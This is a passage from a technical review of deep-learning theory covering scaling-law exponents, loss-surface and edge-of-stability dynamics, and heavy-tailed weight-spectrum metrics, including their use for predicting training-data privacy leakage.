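|---|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and colleagues, WikiText | 0.141 | 72% | 136 times |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | 0.185 | 65% | 42 times |
| Liu and Gore | 1/3 | 46% | 8 times |

Both groups borrow the term "universality class" from physics. Cagnetta and colleagues use it to mean that many architectures share an exponent, which changes with the dataset, whereas Liu and Gore mean that the exponent stays the same across datasets as well.

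Liu and Gore suggest that the theories apply to different stages of training. Early on, a model's probabilities are still spread over many tokens, and the exponent may depend on the data. Later, the probabilities become peaked and softmax sets the exponent to 1/3. This is possible, but if both limits apply and their losses add up, the slower-falling loss eventually dominates, so the smaller exponent should appear last. Liu and Gore's order requires the data limit to weaken with scale, perhaps because long-distance correlations follow a different power law.

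The theories also concern different limits on how far loss falls. Cagnetta and colleagues varied the amount of text, using models large enough and trained well enough that text was the only limit. In Liu and Gore's theory, the limit is the number of training steps. Most large models are trained on each piece of text about once, so steps and text increase together and it is hard to tell which one is the limit.

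In one experiment, researchers could train a model for more steps on the same text, then add new text while keeping the number of steps fixed. Liu and Gore expect repeated text to keep reducing the loss if the dataset is already large and varied. By Cagnetta and colleagues' formula, further gains would soon require new text. In another experiment, researchers could train the same transformer on artificial languages with different values of β and γ but equally peaked next-token probabilities. The exponent should follow γ/(2β) according to Cagnetta and colleagues, but stay at 1/3 according to Liu and Gore. In both experiments, researchers would need to estimate and subtract the loss floor in the same way for every language.

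### Evidence from simplified languages

Barkeshli and colleagues ran something close to the second experiment, training two-layer transformers on texts of increasing complexity. The simplest was a random walk on a network of about 8,000 points, where each token is a point and the next token is a randomly chosen neighbour. The links were random too, so neither the network nor the walk contained any power laws. They also used word pairs with the frequencies found in English, and text generated by very small language models.

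| Training text | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| English word pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer model | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer model | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The first row rules out the idea that power laws in the loss always come from power laws in the data. The power law fitted much better than an exponential curve, the only alternative the researchers tried. They also used a scale-free network, in which a few points have very many links, as in the rich-get-richer models popular in network science. The results were similar, so this structure made little difference.

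The other rows fit neither theory well. The size exponent fell by half as the text became more like real language, whereas Liu and Gore would expect it to stay fixed. They could reply that the simpler texts are less predictable, so the next-token probabilities may not be peaked enough for their theory to apply. The data exponent barely changed from word pairs to web text, which looks like universality, but it was about 0.5 instead of 1/3 or 0.185. The models were very small, and larger ones may behave differently.

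Word frequencies alone can also produce an exact scaling law. In October, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, solved a linear model that guesses the next word from the current one. The model represents the current word with a random embedding of limited width, and the mathematics resembles the random matrix theory behind double descent. If the frequency of the kth most common word falls as k^(−z) with z above 1, the loss caused by the narrow embedding falls as the width to the power −(z − 1). At z = 1, this loss falls only logarithmically, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a width of 224 would still leave half of it.

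Enoch and Dohmatob measured z = 0.94 in two collections of real text, just below the critical value of 1. The model's loss on those texts matched the theory impressively well, though it did not follow a simple power law in width. The result may not apply to language models, because they learn their embeddings instead of keeping them random, and Enoch and Dohmatob did not test a transformer.

### When a fitted law extrapolates badly

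Many developers train all their test models with the same number of tokens per weight, often Hoffmann's figure of about 20. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that a scaling law fitted to such models is unreliable for any other ratio.

Suppose both exponents are 1/3 and the true coefficients are A = 374 and B = 1,076, which are Liu and Gore's values for Chinchilla. If D is always 20N, the reducible loss is

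374/N^(1/3) + 1,076/(20N)^(1/3) ≈ 770/N^(1/3).

A fit with A = 770 and B = 0 would match all of these models equally well. For a model with a billion weights, the true formula and this fit both give a reducible loss of 0.77 at 20 tokens per weight. At 200 tokens per weight, the true value is 0.56, but the fit still gives 0.77 because, with B = 0, extra data don't reduce the loss. This ambiguity is worst when the two exponents are equal. If Liu and Gore are right that they are equal, it should be very common.

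Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million weights. Laws fitted to more varied combinations of N and D predicted new models better in 97.3% of comparisons. They also checked 24 published sets of experiments against a threshold for variety, and 13 failed. Hoffmann's original set passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Most of the failures were mild, so those laws still have some use, although they separate the effects of model size and data poorly. A law fitted at one ratio can be accurate for larger models at that ratio.

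### What evaluators can learn from a loss forecast

People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities want to know in advance what the next model will be able to do. They can use a good loss forecast to estimate how much better it will predict text on average, which can help them decide when to repeat their tests. If a model does much better than forecast, its developers may have found a more efficient method, and forecasts based on older models may no longer apply.

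However, the average loss over all text can hide a change in one ability. Suppose an ability affects one token in 100,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3. The average loss falls by 0.00003, which is 1/200 of the uncertainty in the floor of Liu and Gore's Chinchilla fit. Evaluators therefore need to measure separately how the loss relates to each ability they care about. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly.

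The forecasts also cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems, which can change its abilities a great deal.

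## Where training settles on the loss surface

Scaling laws describe how low the loss gets, but not how training reaches that level. The loss is like the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for every weight, and gradient descent moves downhill from a random starting point. It could end in a local minimum, a hollow where every small step leads uphill although lower ground exists elsewhere. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, small networks often trained unreliably, and many researchers switched to methods whose loss has no such minima. Experimenters later noticed that large networks gave very similar results from different random starts, even though their loss has many local minima.

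### A band of good minima

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) tried to explain this using spin glasses. A spin glass is a magnet with random couplings between its spins, so some pairs have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point in opposite directions. No arrangement gives every pair its lower energy, and the total energy can have an enormous number of local minima.

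The link to networks comes from multiplying out the layers. In a ReLU network, the output is a sum over all the paths from the inputs to the output. Each path contributes its input times every weight along the way, provided that all its neurons are active. With H layers of weights, each term contains a product of H weights. The energy of one kind of spin glass has the same form:

E(w) = c Σ X_(ij…k) wᵢ wⱼ … w_k,

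where each term has H weights, every X is a random number and c is a constant.

Mathematicians had already located this energy's stationary points, the places where the slope is zero. In a very large system, all the local minima lie in a band between the lowest energy and a threshold at −2Λ√((H−1)/H), where Λ grows with the size of the network. Stationary points above the band are almost all saddles, with many directions that lead down.

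Choromanska and colleagues concluded that a large network is very unlikely to get stuck at a high loss. They expected training to stop near the top of the band, with a loss slightly above the minimum. Reaching the lowest point from there would take exponentially long, but they saw little reason to try, because that point often overfits the training data.

The mapping needs several assumptions, which the paper itself calls "possibly unrealistic":

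| Assumption | In a real network |
|---|---|
| Inputs are random numbers, with an independent one for each path | Images have structure, and one pixel feeds many paths |
| All paths are equally likely to be active, whatever the input | The input and the weights determine which neurons are active |
| A few distinct weight values are enough | There is some support, since up to 95% of weights can be redundant |
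| These values occur evenly throughout the network | Nobody has shown this for practical networks |
| The sum of the squared weights is fixed | It changes during ordinary training |

The assumptions about inputs, active paths and squared weights are false for ordinary networks. Together, they also remove the labels from the formula or reduce them to an added constant, so the theory describes the same surface whether the labels are correct or random.

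Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks, each with a single hidden layer of 25 to 500 neurons, on shrunken images of handwritten digits. As the networks got wider, the results clustered more tightly and poor outcomes became rarer. The correlation between training loss and test loss also fell, from 0.76 to 0.41, which supports the view that the lowest training loss is not worth seeking.

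However, this is weak evidence for the spin-glass theory. The theory describes training loss, but the main comparison used test loss, rescaled by a fitted formula. The experiment also used networks with one hidden layer, for which H = 2 and the spin-glass energy is quadratic. Such an energy normally has only two minima, which are mirror images of each other, so the experiment could not test the claim about a band of many minima.

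Experimenters already knew that large networks give similar results, so the band explains this after the fact. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the calculation beyond ReLU but still described the original assumptions as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has stopped deriving explicit links to spin glasses and instead uses similar models to study gradient descent.

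### How far training resembles a glass

The spin-glass theory also predicted that training gets stuck above the lowest loss, a claim that was easier to test. Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) checked this in *Comparing Dynamics* by comparing networks with a standard spin-glass model that had been suddenly cooled. Such a system never settles completely. It "ages", changing more slowly the longer it has been cold.

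To look for ageing in networks, they measured how far the weights moved between two points in training, and repeated this from many starting times. They tested four networks, ranging from one with a single hidden layer to an 18-layer residual network, on several image datasets.

The analogy partly held. The networks aged while the loss was falling, probably for the same reason as the glass model. Training slowed because more and more directions became nearly flat, not because it had to climb over barriers.

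At the end of training, the networks no longer behaved like the glass model. The glass model stays stuck in high, wide minima and keeps ageing, but the networks reached a loss close to zero and stopped ageing. Their weights then drifted along the bottom of the landscape, roughly like particles diffusing in a liquid, although the runs of the 18-layer network were too short to show this clearly. The prediction that large networks get stuck above the lowest loss therefore failed.

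Baity-Jesi and colleagues did find glassy behaviour in a network with only 10 hidden neurons. Its loss levelled off well above zero, and its weights moved much like the arrows in the glass model. The spin-glass mapping is supposed to become accurate as networks grow, so one would expect almost the reverse. The team suggested that a phase transition separates networks with too few weights from those with plenty, an idea close to the jamming transition discussed under double descent.

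Later work also changed the picture of the loss surface by suggesting that, in large networks, the lowest regions are connected rather than isolated. Huang and Deng describe experiments in which curved paths of almost zero loss connect the end points of separate training runs. They also cite a proof that, in sufficiently large networks of certain types, all the lowest points belong to a single connected region.

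### Do networks tune themselves to a critical point?

A magnet is at its critical point only if someone sets the temperature correctly. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems reach a critical point without such tuning, and called this self-organized criticality. Their example was a model sandpile in which grains fall one at a time. Any spot with too many grains topples onto its neighbours, which may then topple too.

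While a sandpile's slope is shallow, avalanches are small and sand builds up. When the slope is too steep, large avalanches carry sand off the edge. The pile therefore settles at a slope in between, where avalanches of every size occur and their sizes follow a power law.

Neuroscientists have looked for the same pattern in brains. *Self-organized criticality in neural network models* (2012) traces this work to John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz, who recorded slices of rat cortex with a grid of electrodes and published their findings in 2003. They saw bursts of activity separated by silence, and the sizes of the bursts followed a power law. Others later reported similar bursts in anaesthetized rats and awake monkeys.

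The power law alone doesn't show that the cortex is critical. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) cites Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe, who found that a random process can produce power laws if one counts only the peaks above a threshold. Such a process has no critical point and doesn't organize itself. Some models of critical brains also lose their power law when they include a realistic number of inhibitory neurons. Better evidence would be that the largest avalanches grow with the size of the system, and that the system returns to the critical point after a disturbance.

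An ordinary layered network has no spontaneous bursts, because each signal passes through it once. The closest thing to an avalanche is a small change in the input that grows or dies out from layer to layer. The quantity χ₁ from the edge-of-chaos theory measures that growth or decay, so a self-organizing network would move to χ₁ = 1 during training and stay there.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, came close to testing this. They trained a tanh network with one hidden layer on small pictures of clothing. To define order and chaos, they imagined feeding the hidden layer's output back into the same layer repeatedly, which the network never does. In their set-up, the edge of chaos is where the weight variance, again multiplied by the width, equals 1.

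The variance started at 0.25 and rose steadily during training. Test loss was lowest when the variance was close to 1, but the variance kept rising and the network moved into the chaotic phase. To hold the network at the edge of that phase, Zhang and colleagues had to add weight decay of a particular strength, 0.00009, which also gave the best test accuracy.

Weights that start small and keep growing must eventually cross the edge, so the crossing is not evidence of self-organization. The match between the edge and the best test results is more interesting, although it comes from one simple network and one dataset. Self-organized criticality failed as a prediction for this network, because someone had to choose the weight decay and the network did not tune itself to a critical point. This single case can't settle whether the prediction holds for deeper networks, and neither can the brain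 studies, because they concern a very different kind of network.

### The edge of stability

Training brings the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss surface at the current weights, to a special value without anyone aiming for it. This effect is called the edge of stability. It concerns successive training steps, unlike the similarly named edge of chaos, which is about successive layers.

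The special value comes from gradient descent on a parabola. Let the loss be ½ax², where x is the distance from the minimum and a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, so each step changes x to

x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

With a learning rate η of 0.01 and a curvature a of 210, the factor is 1 − 2.1 = −1.1. Each step jumps across the minimum and lands 10% further away on the other side, so after ten steps the error is 2.6 times as large. With a curvature of 190, the factor is −0.9 and the error shrinks. The boundary between the two cases is a = 2/η, or 200 in this example, where the factor equals −1.

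A loss surface with many weights has a different curvature in each direction. If the surface were exactly quadratic, training would diverge if the largest curvature exceeded 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Textbook theory therefore assumed that successful training stays below this limit.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured the sharpness in networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step. The paper found that the sharpness nearly always rises until it reaches 2/η. The weights then start to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the loss jumps. But instead of diverging, training continues with the sharpness at or slightly above 2/η, and the loss keeps falling in the long run despite many short rises.

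This happened in eleven types of small image network with two loss functions, in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. Reducing the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run made the sharpness immediately start rising again, and it stopped near 300. But with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, sharpness tends to drop at the end of training. It also rises less in very wide networks, and doesn't rise at all in the frozen-feature limit.

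Training would be very slow if it stayed below the limit. In one standard image network, the sharpness would have risen unchecked from 6.3 to about 2,228. A learning rate small enough to remain stable throughout would have needed at least 16,622 steps, but a rate of 0.16 finished training in 329.

### Why training doesn't blow up

The parabola explains why the swings start, but not why they stop. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the reason in how the curvature changes from place to place. Suppose the weights are in a long valley. Let z be the position along the valley, x the distance from its centre line and S(z) its curvature. Being off-centre then adds ½S(z)x² to the loss, and the slope of this extra loss along the valley is

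½S′(z)x².

If the valley gets narrower ahead, S′ is positive, and gradient descent pushes the weights back to where the valley is wider. There is no push when the weights are on the centre line. Doubling the size of the swings makes the push four times as strong.

This produces a feedback loop. If y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, each training step changes x and y roughly as follows:

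x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − βx²/2)

Here α measures how strongly training pushes towards sharper regions, and β measures how strongly the swings push it back towards flatter ones. In the example above, y is 10 and the first line again gives a factor of −1.1. While y is positive, the swings grow. Once they are large enough, y falls below zero, the swings shrink, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

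Damian and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. The swings correspond to the predators, which multiply when prey is plentiful and decline after eating too much of it.

They tested a more exact version of these equations on a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a two-layer transformer that judged the sentiment of film reviews. The equations closely tracked the loss, the sharpness and the path of the weights. Some other runs, especially those with a different loss function, required a more general version.

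The theory assumes that sharpness rises, but nobody has fully explained why it does. The theory also covers only one unstable direction at a time. In practice, several often reach the limit together, and their swings interact in complicated, often chaotic ways.

### Following the average path

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by calculating only the average path. The swings to either side cancel in the average, except for their push towards flatter regions. With one unstable direction, the average path follows

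dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where w stands for the weights, S for the sharpness and σ² for the average squared size of the swings. They called this a central flow.

Experiments show that the sharpness stays near 2/η, so the remaining unknown, σ², is set to the one value that keeps it exactly there. This is equivalent to following the ordinary downhill direction minus the part that would increase the sharpness. A similar argument works for any number of unstable directions.

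The central flow can't predict the plateau, which is one of its inputs, but it does predict where the weights go, how large the swings are and how the smoothed loss falls. These predictions come from derivatives of the loss, which the researchers recalculated along the way, rather than from fitting a curve to the training run.

They tested the central flow on six networks: a convolutional network, a residual network, two transformers (one for images and one for sequences) and two other sequence models. The networks were trained either on a subset of CIFAR-10 or to sort short sequences. In most runs the central flow stayed close to the actual training path for a long time, while the standard approximation, which ignores the swings, drifted away. The loss along the central flow also fell steadily even when the measured loss jumped up and down, so the jumps did not mean that training had stopped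 making progress.

The flow matched actual training less closely at high learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with activation functions whose slope changes abruptly, such as ReLU. The match was also often worse with cross-entropy than with squared error. Calculating the flow takes so much computing that it is practical only for small networks.

The same method gave a new result about RMSProp, a relative of Adam that adjusts the step size for each weight. Researchers usually describe such optimizers as adapting to the local curvature. According to the central flow, RMSProp also moves towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed this tendency from the equations, the simulated training entered sharper regions and slowed down.

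### Credit for the plateau and its theory

Experimenters discovered the plateau, but earlier work had partly anticipated it. In 2018 Wu and co-authors reported that full-batch training ended with a sharpness close to 2/η. In 2020 Stanisław Jastrzębski and co-authors conjectured the whole pattern from small-batch experiments, but they did not run the full-batch experiments that would have shown it. Their conjecture was not quite an advance prediction, because part of the result was already known.

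Cohen, Kaur and colleagues came closer with momentum, a variant of gradient descent that carries over part of the previous step. They used the parabola to calculate the limits for two kinds of momentum. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 90% of each step carried over, for example, the limits are 380 and 136 instead of 200. In their experiments, the sharpness levelled off at the calculated limit for every setting they tried. Gabriel Goh had published the first of these limits in 2017, but as a result about quadratic functions rather than trained networks. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues published their claim about networks together with the test, so readers can't check whether they made it before seeing the result.

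The self-stabilization equations count as an independent calculation. The plateau and the swings were already known, but the numbers in the equations came from derivatives of the loss. The central flow's paths and loss curves also count as independent calculations. The RMSProp result is closer to an advance prediction, although the researchers removed the steering from the equations rather than from the training algorithm itself.

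Complex systems science contributed little directly. The researchers worked mainly in machine learning and started from calculus and optimization theory. Damian and colleagues noticed the predator–prey connection only after deriving their equations, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues left the links to dynamical systems theory for future work. Their averaging loosely resembles that used in statistical physics, since the details of the swings hardly matter once their average size is known.

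Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the mathematics of dynamical systems more directly. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, they built a simple function whose sharpness also ends up just below 2/η during training. Training on it shows bifurcations, which are sudden changes in the type of long-run behaviour, such as from resting at one value to alternating between two. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) uses the same mathematics. On a broad definition of complexity, some of this work could count as complexity science. On Krakauer's narrow definition it probably could not, because the central flow would be the same for any loss surface of that shape, whether or not it came from a network.

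The plateau looks a little like the sandpile, since both involve a slow build-up, a limit and a release. They differ in that the experimenter sets the plateau's limit of 2/η by choosing the learning rate, and the simplest theory of the plateau describes regular cycles rather than avalanches of every size. Simon and colleagues, who include Jeremy Cohen, classify the edge of stability as a simple empirical law, like Kepler's or Boyle's.

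In most real training, which uses small batches of examples, the sharpness doesn't settle at a value that anyone can calculate from the learning rate. High learning rates and small batches still lead to flatter regions. Self-stabilization may also explain why warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually, helps. The sharpness can then fall a little at a time, whereas a high rate from the start might make training diverge before the feedback takes effect.

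The theory could help safety researchers tell a harmless jump in the loss from a fault, at least in small full-batch experiments. It is much less useful for finding out what a network has learned, because it describes only the shape of the loss surface.

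## Judging a model from the spectra of its weights

Measuring a network's sharpness requires computing its loss, which takes data. Companies often publish a model's weights but keep its training data private. Charles Martin, of the firm Calculation Consulting, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at Berkeley, have developed a method that needs only the weights. They call the theory behind it heavy-tailed self-regularization, and the free program WeightWatcher does the calculations.

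### From a weight matrix to an exponent

The weights between two layers form a matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is the larger number. The method starts from the layer's correlation matrix,

X = WᵀW/N.

This matrix has M eigenvalues, and each one measures how strongly the layer amplifies signals along one direction. Together they make up the layer's spectrum.

An untrained layer is random, so its eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which is also used in the theory of double descent. If the weights have variance 1, nearly all the eigenvalues lie between (1 − √(M/N))² and (1 + √(M/N))². For a 1,000 by 250 matrix (N = 1,000, M = 250), the limits are 0.25 and 2.25. An eigenvalue of 10 would be a clear sign that training has added structure to the layer.

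Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, list the six phases that a layer can go through according to the theory:

| Phase | Spectrum |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Looks the same as that of a random matrix |
| Bleeding-out | Shows the first small departures from randomness |
| Bulk and spikes | A few large eigenvalues stand clear of a random bulk |
| Bulk-decay | The bulk itself loses its random shape |
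| Heavy-tailed | Eigenvalues of very different sizes follow a power law |
| Rank collapse | The layer has lost most of its information |

The heavy tail supposedly arises because training picks up correlations of many different strengths in the data, which produce eigenvalues of many sizes. Nobody sets this shape, so the idea loosely resembles self-organized criticality. Training with smaller batches tends to move a layer further down the table.

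To measure how heavy the tail is, the program fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues, with a density proportional to λ^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 4, one in eight of the tail eigenvalues is more than twice the value where the tail starts, and if α is 2, half of them are. According to the theory, α is between 2 and 4 in a well-trained layer. A higher value suggests that the layer has learned too little, and a value below 2 suggests overfitting.

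The program also has to choose where the tail starts, and this choice can change α a great deal. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, quote a rule of thumb that a power law is meaningful only if it holds over two or three factors of ten. With an α of 3, only one tail eigenvalue in 10,000 would be over 100 times the starting value, so a layer would need roughly 10,000 tail eigenvalues to span even two factors of ten. Many of the layers in that paper were only 256 or 512 neurons wide, so it is safer to treat α as a summary of how steeply the tail falls than as evidence of a true power law.

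The exponent ignores the overall size of the weights. To score a whole network, Martin and Mahoney combine it with the largest eigenvalue in each layer:

α̂ = Σ αₗ log₁₀ λₗᵐᵃˣ,

where the sum runs over the layers l. (In practice they often divide by the number of layers.) A layer with an α of 3 and a largest eigenvalue of 100 contributes 6. Lower scores should mean better networks.

### Published models, old and new

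Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020; journal version 2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, applied the method to hundreds of vision and language models that others had trained and published. They compared α̂ with norms, which measure only the size of the weights. Norms tracked accuracy well among well-trained models but often failed to separate them from badly trained ones. The power-law measures did better at both. However, the table that summarizes 108 of the models includes only architectures where the trend ran in the expected direction, so it can't show how often the method fails.

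Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney, retested α̂ and several other measures on networks that classify ImageNet photos (*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, 2026). The numbers below are rank correlations with test accuracy. The theory predicts negative values, and −1 would be a perfect ranking.

| Networks | α̂ | Sum of squared weights | Largest eigenvalue | α alone |
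|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three families from the 2021 test, original weights | −0.87 | −0.88 | −0.89 | 0.54 |
| Eight families, weights as of May 2026 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Networks that use dropout | −0.45 | −0.42 | −0.66 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.07 | 0.17 | −0.31 | 0.77 |

On the original weights, α̂ does very well, but the plain norms do just as well, so including α did not improve the results. Within the ResNet family, α̂ and the norms all rank the networks perfectly, and so does the number of layers, which is given in each network's name (ResNet-18 to ResNet-152).

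The second row is a failed prediction, because networks with higher, supposedly worse scores tended to be more accurate. The row covers more kinds of network, which partly explains the failure, but the weights also matter. For ResNets alone, the correlation for α̂ went from −1.00 with the original weights to −0.20 with the newer ones. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the newer weights are over-regularized because developers have tuned them so finely. This may be true, but somebody choosing a network in 2026 would be choosing among networks with the newer weights.

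### A trend that reverses

Most published models are good, so they are a poor test of whether a measure can detect bad ones. A contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 provided a better sample. Its organizers released about 150 image classifiers, some deliberately mediocre, and asked for measures that predict how well each would do on new data. The networks in each group had the same depth and differed mainly in training settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay.

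Martin and Mahoney found that the rank correlation between α alone and test accuracy had the predicted sign in all ten groups. It averaged −0.41 for networks trained on small photos and −0.63 for those trained on pictures of house numbers. This is probably the best evidence for the theory, since other people had trained the networks. It was not an advance prediction, however, because Martin and Mahoney started using α alone only after a preliminary look at the contest data. For α̂, the measure they had already published, the average correlation was −0.53 on the house numbers but 0.11 on the photos, which is close to zero and has the wrong sign. They think many of the photo networks were overtrained.

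They also noticed that some trends reversed when they pooled the groups, an effect that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. These invented numbers show how it works:

| Network | Layers | α | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3.0 | 82% |
| B | 7 | 3.4 | 80% |
| C | 7 | 3.8 | 78% |
| D | 13 | 4.0 | 92% |
| E | 13 | 4.4 | 90% |
| F | 13 | 4.8 | 88% |

Among networks of the same depth, accuracy falls by 5 points for each unit of α, as the theory predicts. But a straight line fitted to all six networks rises by about 5.5 points per unit, because the deeper networks have both higher α and higher accuracy. Someone who used α to choose between A and F would pick the less accurate network.

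The house-number networks showed this pattern, and their largest eigenvalues showed the opposite one. In the pooled data, better networks had smaller largest eigenvalues, as traditional learning theory predicts, but within each group they had larger ones. Multiplying the two measures can cancel both reversals. Suppose the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue averages 1.0 in the shallow networks above and 0.7 in the deep ones. The scores are then 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 for A to C and about 2.8, 3.1 and 3.4 for D to F, and accuracy falls as the score rises, both within each group and overall. Martin and Mahoney think this is why α̂ had worked on published models. This is plausible, but the cancellation depends on how depth affects the two measures, which may differ in other collections of networks.

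### Translation models and BERT

In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), again including Martin and Mahoney, tested 28 measures on language models. They trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying the amount of data, learning rate, width and depth.

Measures of the tail's shape, such as α, generally tracked translation quality better than norms did. Norms tracked the gap between training and test scores, which can be a misleading measure of quality. For example, a model that scores 25 on its training sentences and 22 on new ones has a smaller gap than a model that scores 40 and 30, but it translates worse.

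Two details weaken the case for power laws. When the team followed each model through training, the measure with the highest median correlation came from fitting an exponential curve, which doesn't have a heavy tail. When they added models trained with very high learning rates, the overall trend reversed, as in the contest. Yang and colleagues reply that the theory is meant for well-trained models, and that a badly trained one can easily spoil the correlation. But someone who has only the weights may be using α to find out whether a model is well trained, and so can't know whether the theory applies.

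The team also downloaded 51 published transformers, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and assumed that the larger models in a family were better. They then checked whether each measure ranked the models in that order. The assumption is reasonable, but it makes size the standard of quality, so the test can't show that α predicts quality better than size does. Even so, no measure ranked the models very well. One spectral measure ranked shallow BERT models above deeper ones.

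### Why should a heavy tail help?

In *SETOL* ("semi-empirical theory of learning"), Martin and Hinrichs (2025) try to derive the exponents from statistical physics. They follow the example of nuclear physics, where a formula from 1935 treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid but needs experimental data to make accurate predictions. SETOL similarly takes a layer's measured spectrum as input and calculates a measure of the layer's quality, using a version of the student–teacher set-up that physicists had used to study double descent.

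According to Martin and Hinrichs, α = 2 marks ideal learning and is the boundary between generalizing and overfitting. The average of a pure power law also becomes infinite at this value. They derive a second condition for ideal learning and report that it agrees remarkably well with α, both in a small three-layer network and in large published models. Both measures come from the same spectrum, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with test accuracy would be. Earlier work had already linked α = 2 to the best layers, so the derivation explains that value after the fact.

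Wilson and colleagues take a different route, through Bayesian statistics. They calculate a "free energy" for the features that a network has learned, with lower values meaning better features. If the network fits its training data exactly, using the smallest final-layer weights that can do so, the free energy depends only on those weights, apart from terms that are equal for all models trained on the same data. With the most natural choice of scale, it is

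constant + ½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean).

Four eigenvalues of 1 have equal arithmetic and geometric means, so the second term is zero. The eigenvalues 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.4 also have an arithmetic mean of 1, but their geometric mean is 0.59, so the term is 0.27. The formula therefore favours an even spectrum over a heavy-tailed one, which is very uneven.

Wilson and colleagues prove that, within the family of heavy-tailed spectra they study, the free energy is lowest in the limit where the spectrum becomes the random Marchenko–Pastur one. They add that a trained network mostly can't reach this limit, because random weights don't fit complicated data, and that the best available spectrum is the one closest to it. This is an odd result for a paper about why heavy tails are good, because it makes a heavy tail look more like an unwanted consequence of fitting the data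 than a cause of good performance.

They also point out that the optimal heaviness in their theory is 2, which agrees with the older theory. But this value depends on how they define heaviness. Under another definition they give, the optimum is 1, which they note matches a different earlier result.

The free energy predicts accuracy in some cases. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.71 across the eight vision families with newer weights, where α̂ had failed. It was −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series. But two unrelated rankings of six models would correlate at least as strongly, in either direction, about 17% of the time for the Pythia result and 10% for the Qwen result. Bigger models in a family also tend to score higher, so a ranking by size would be hard to beat. The free energy was not useful for vision transformers or networks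 with dropout before the last layer, and the researchers left both out of the main vision result.

They also followed single networks through training. For a ResNet-50, the free energy tracked the test loss with a correlation of 0.93. But they had to set one constant using the point in training where test error was lowest, which nobody can know without test data. When they calculated the constant from the weights at each step instead, the correlation was poor. Language models didn't need this adjustment, but their test loss falls fairly steadily, so almost anything that changes steadily during training would track it, including the number of steps completed.

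In another experiment, they trained a network on photos with shuffled labels, so no network could be expected to beat 10% accuracy on new photos. Their heavy-tailed family still fitted the spectrum very well, so a good fit is no evidence that a network has learned anything true. Nor does a good fit prove that the tail was heavy, because the family also includes nearly random shapes.

### Which networks leak their training data?

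Martin or Mahoney helped write every study of α discussed so far. Preen and Smith, at the University of the West of England, instead used WeightWatcher to study whether a model reveals whose records it was trained on. Hospitals and statistical agencies let researchers train models on confidential records in secure facilities, and someone has to check each model for such leaks before it can leave. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. The strongest attacks require training dozens of similar networks for comparison, which takes a lot of computation.

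Preen and Smith asked whether the spectrum could replace some of this work. They trained 44 small networks on photos and 44 on a table of numerical data, and attacked each with the help of 64 comparison networks. One of their spectral measures was the stable rank, the sum of a layer's eigenvalues divided by the largest. For eigenvalues of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 the stable rank is 2, while for five equal eigenvalues it is 5. Another, the log α-norm, combines the size and shape of the spectrum, much like α̂. These are the rank correlations with the attacker's success:

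| Measure | Overall success, photos | Overall success, table | Success with few false alarms, photos | Success with few false alarms, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

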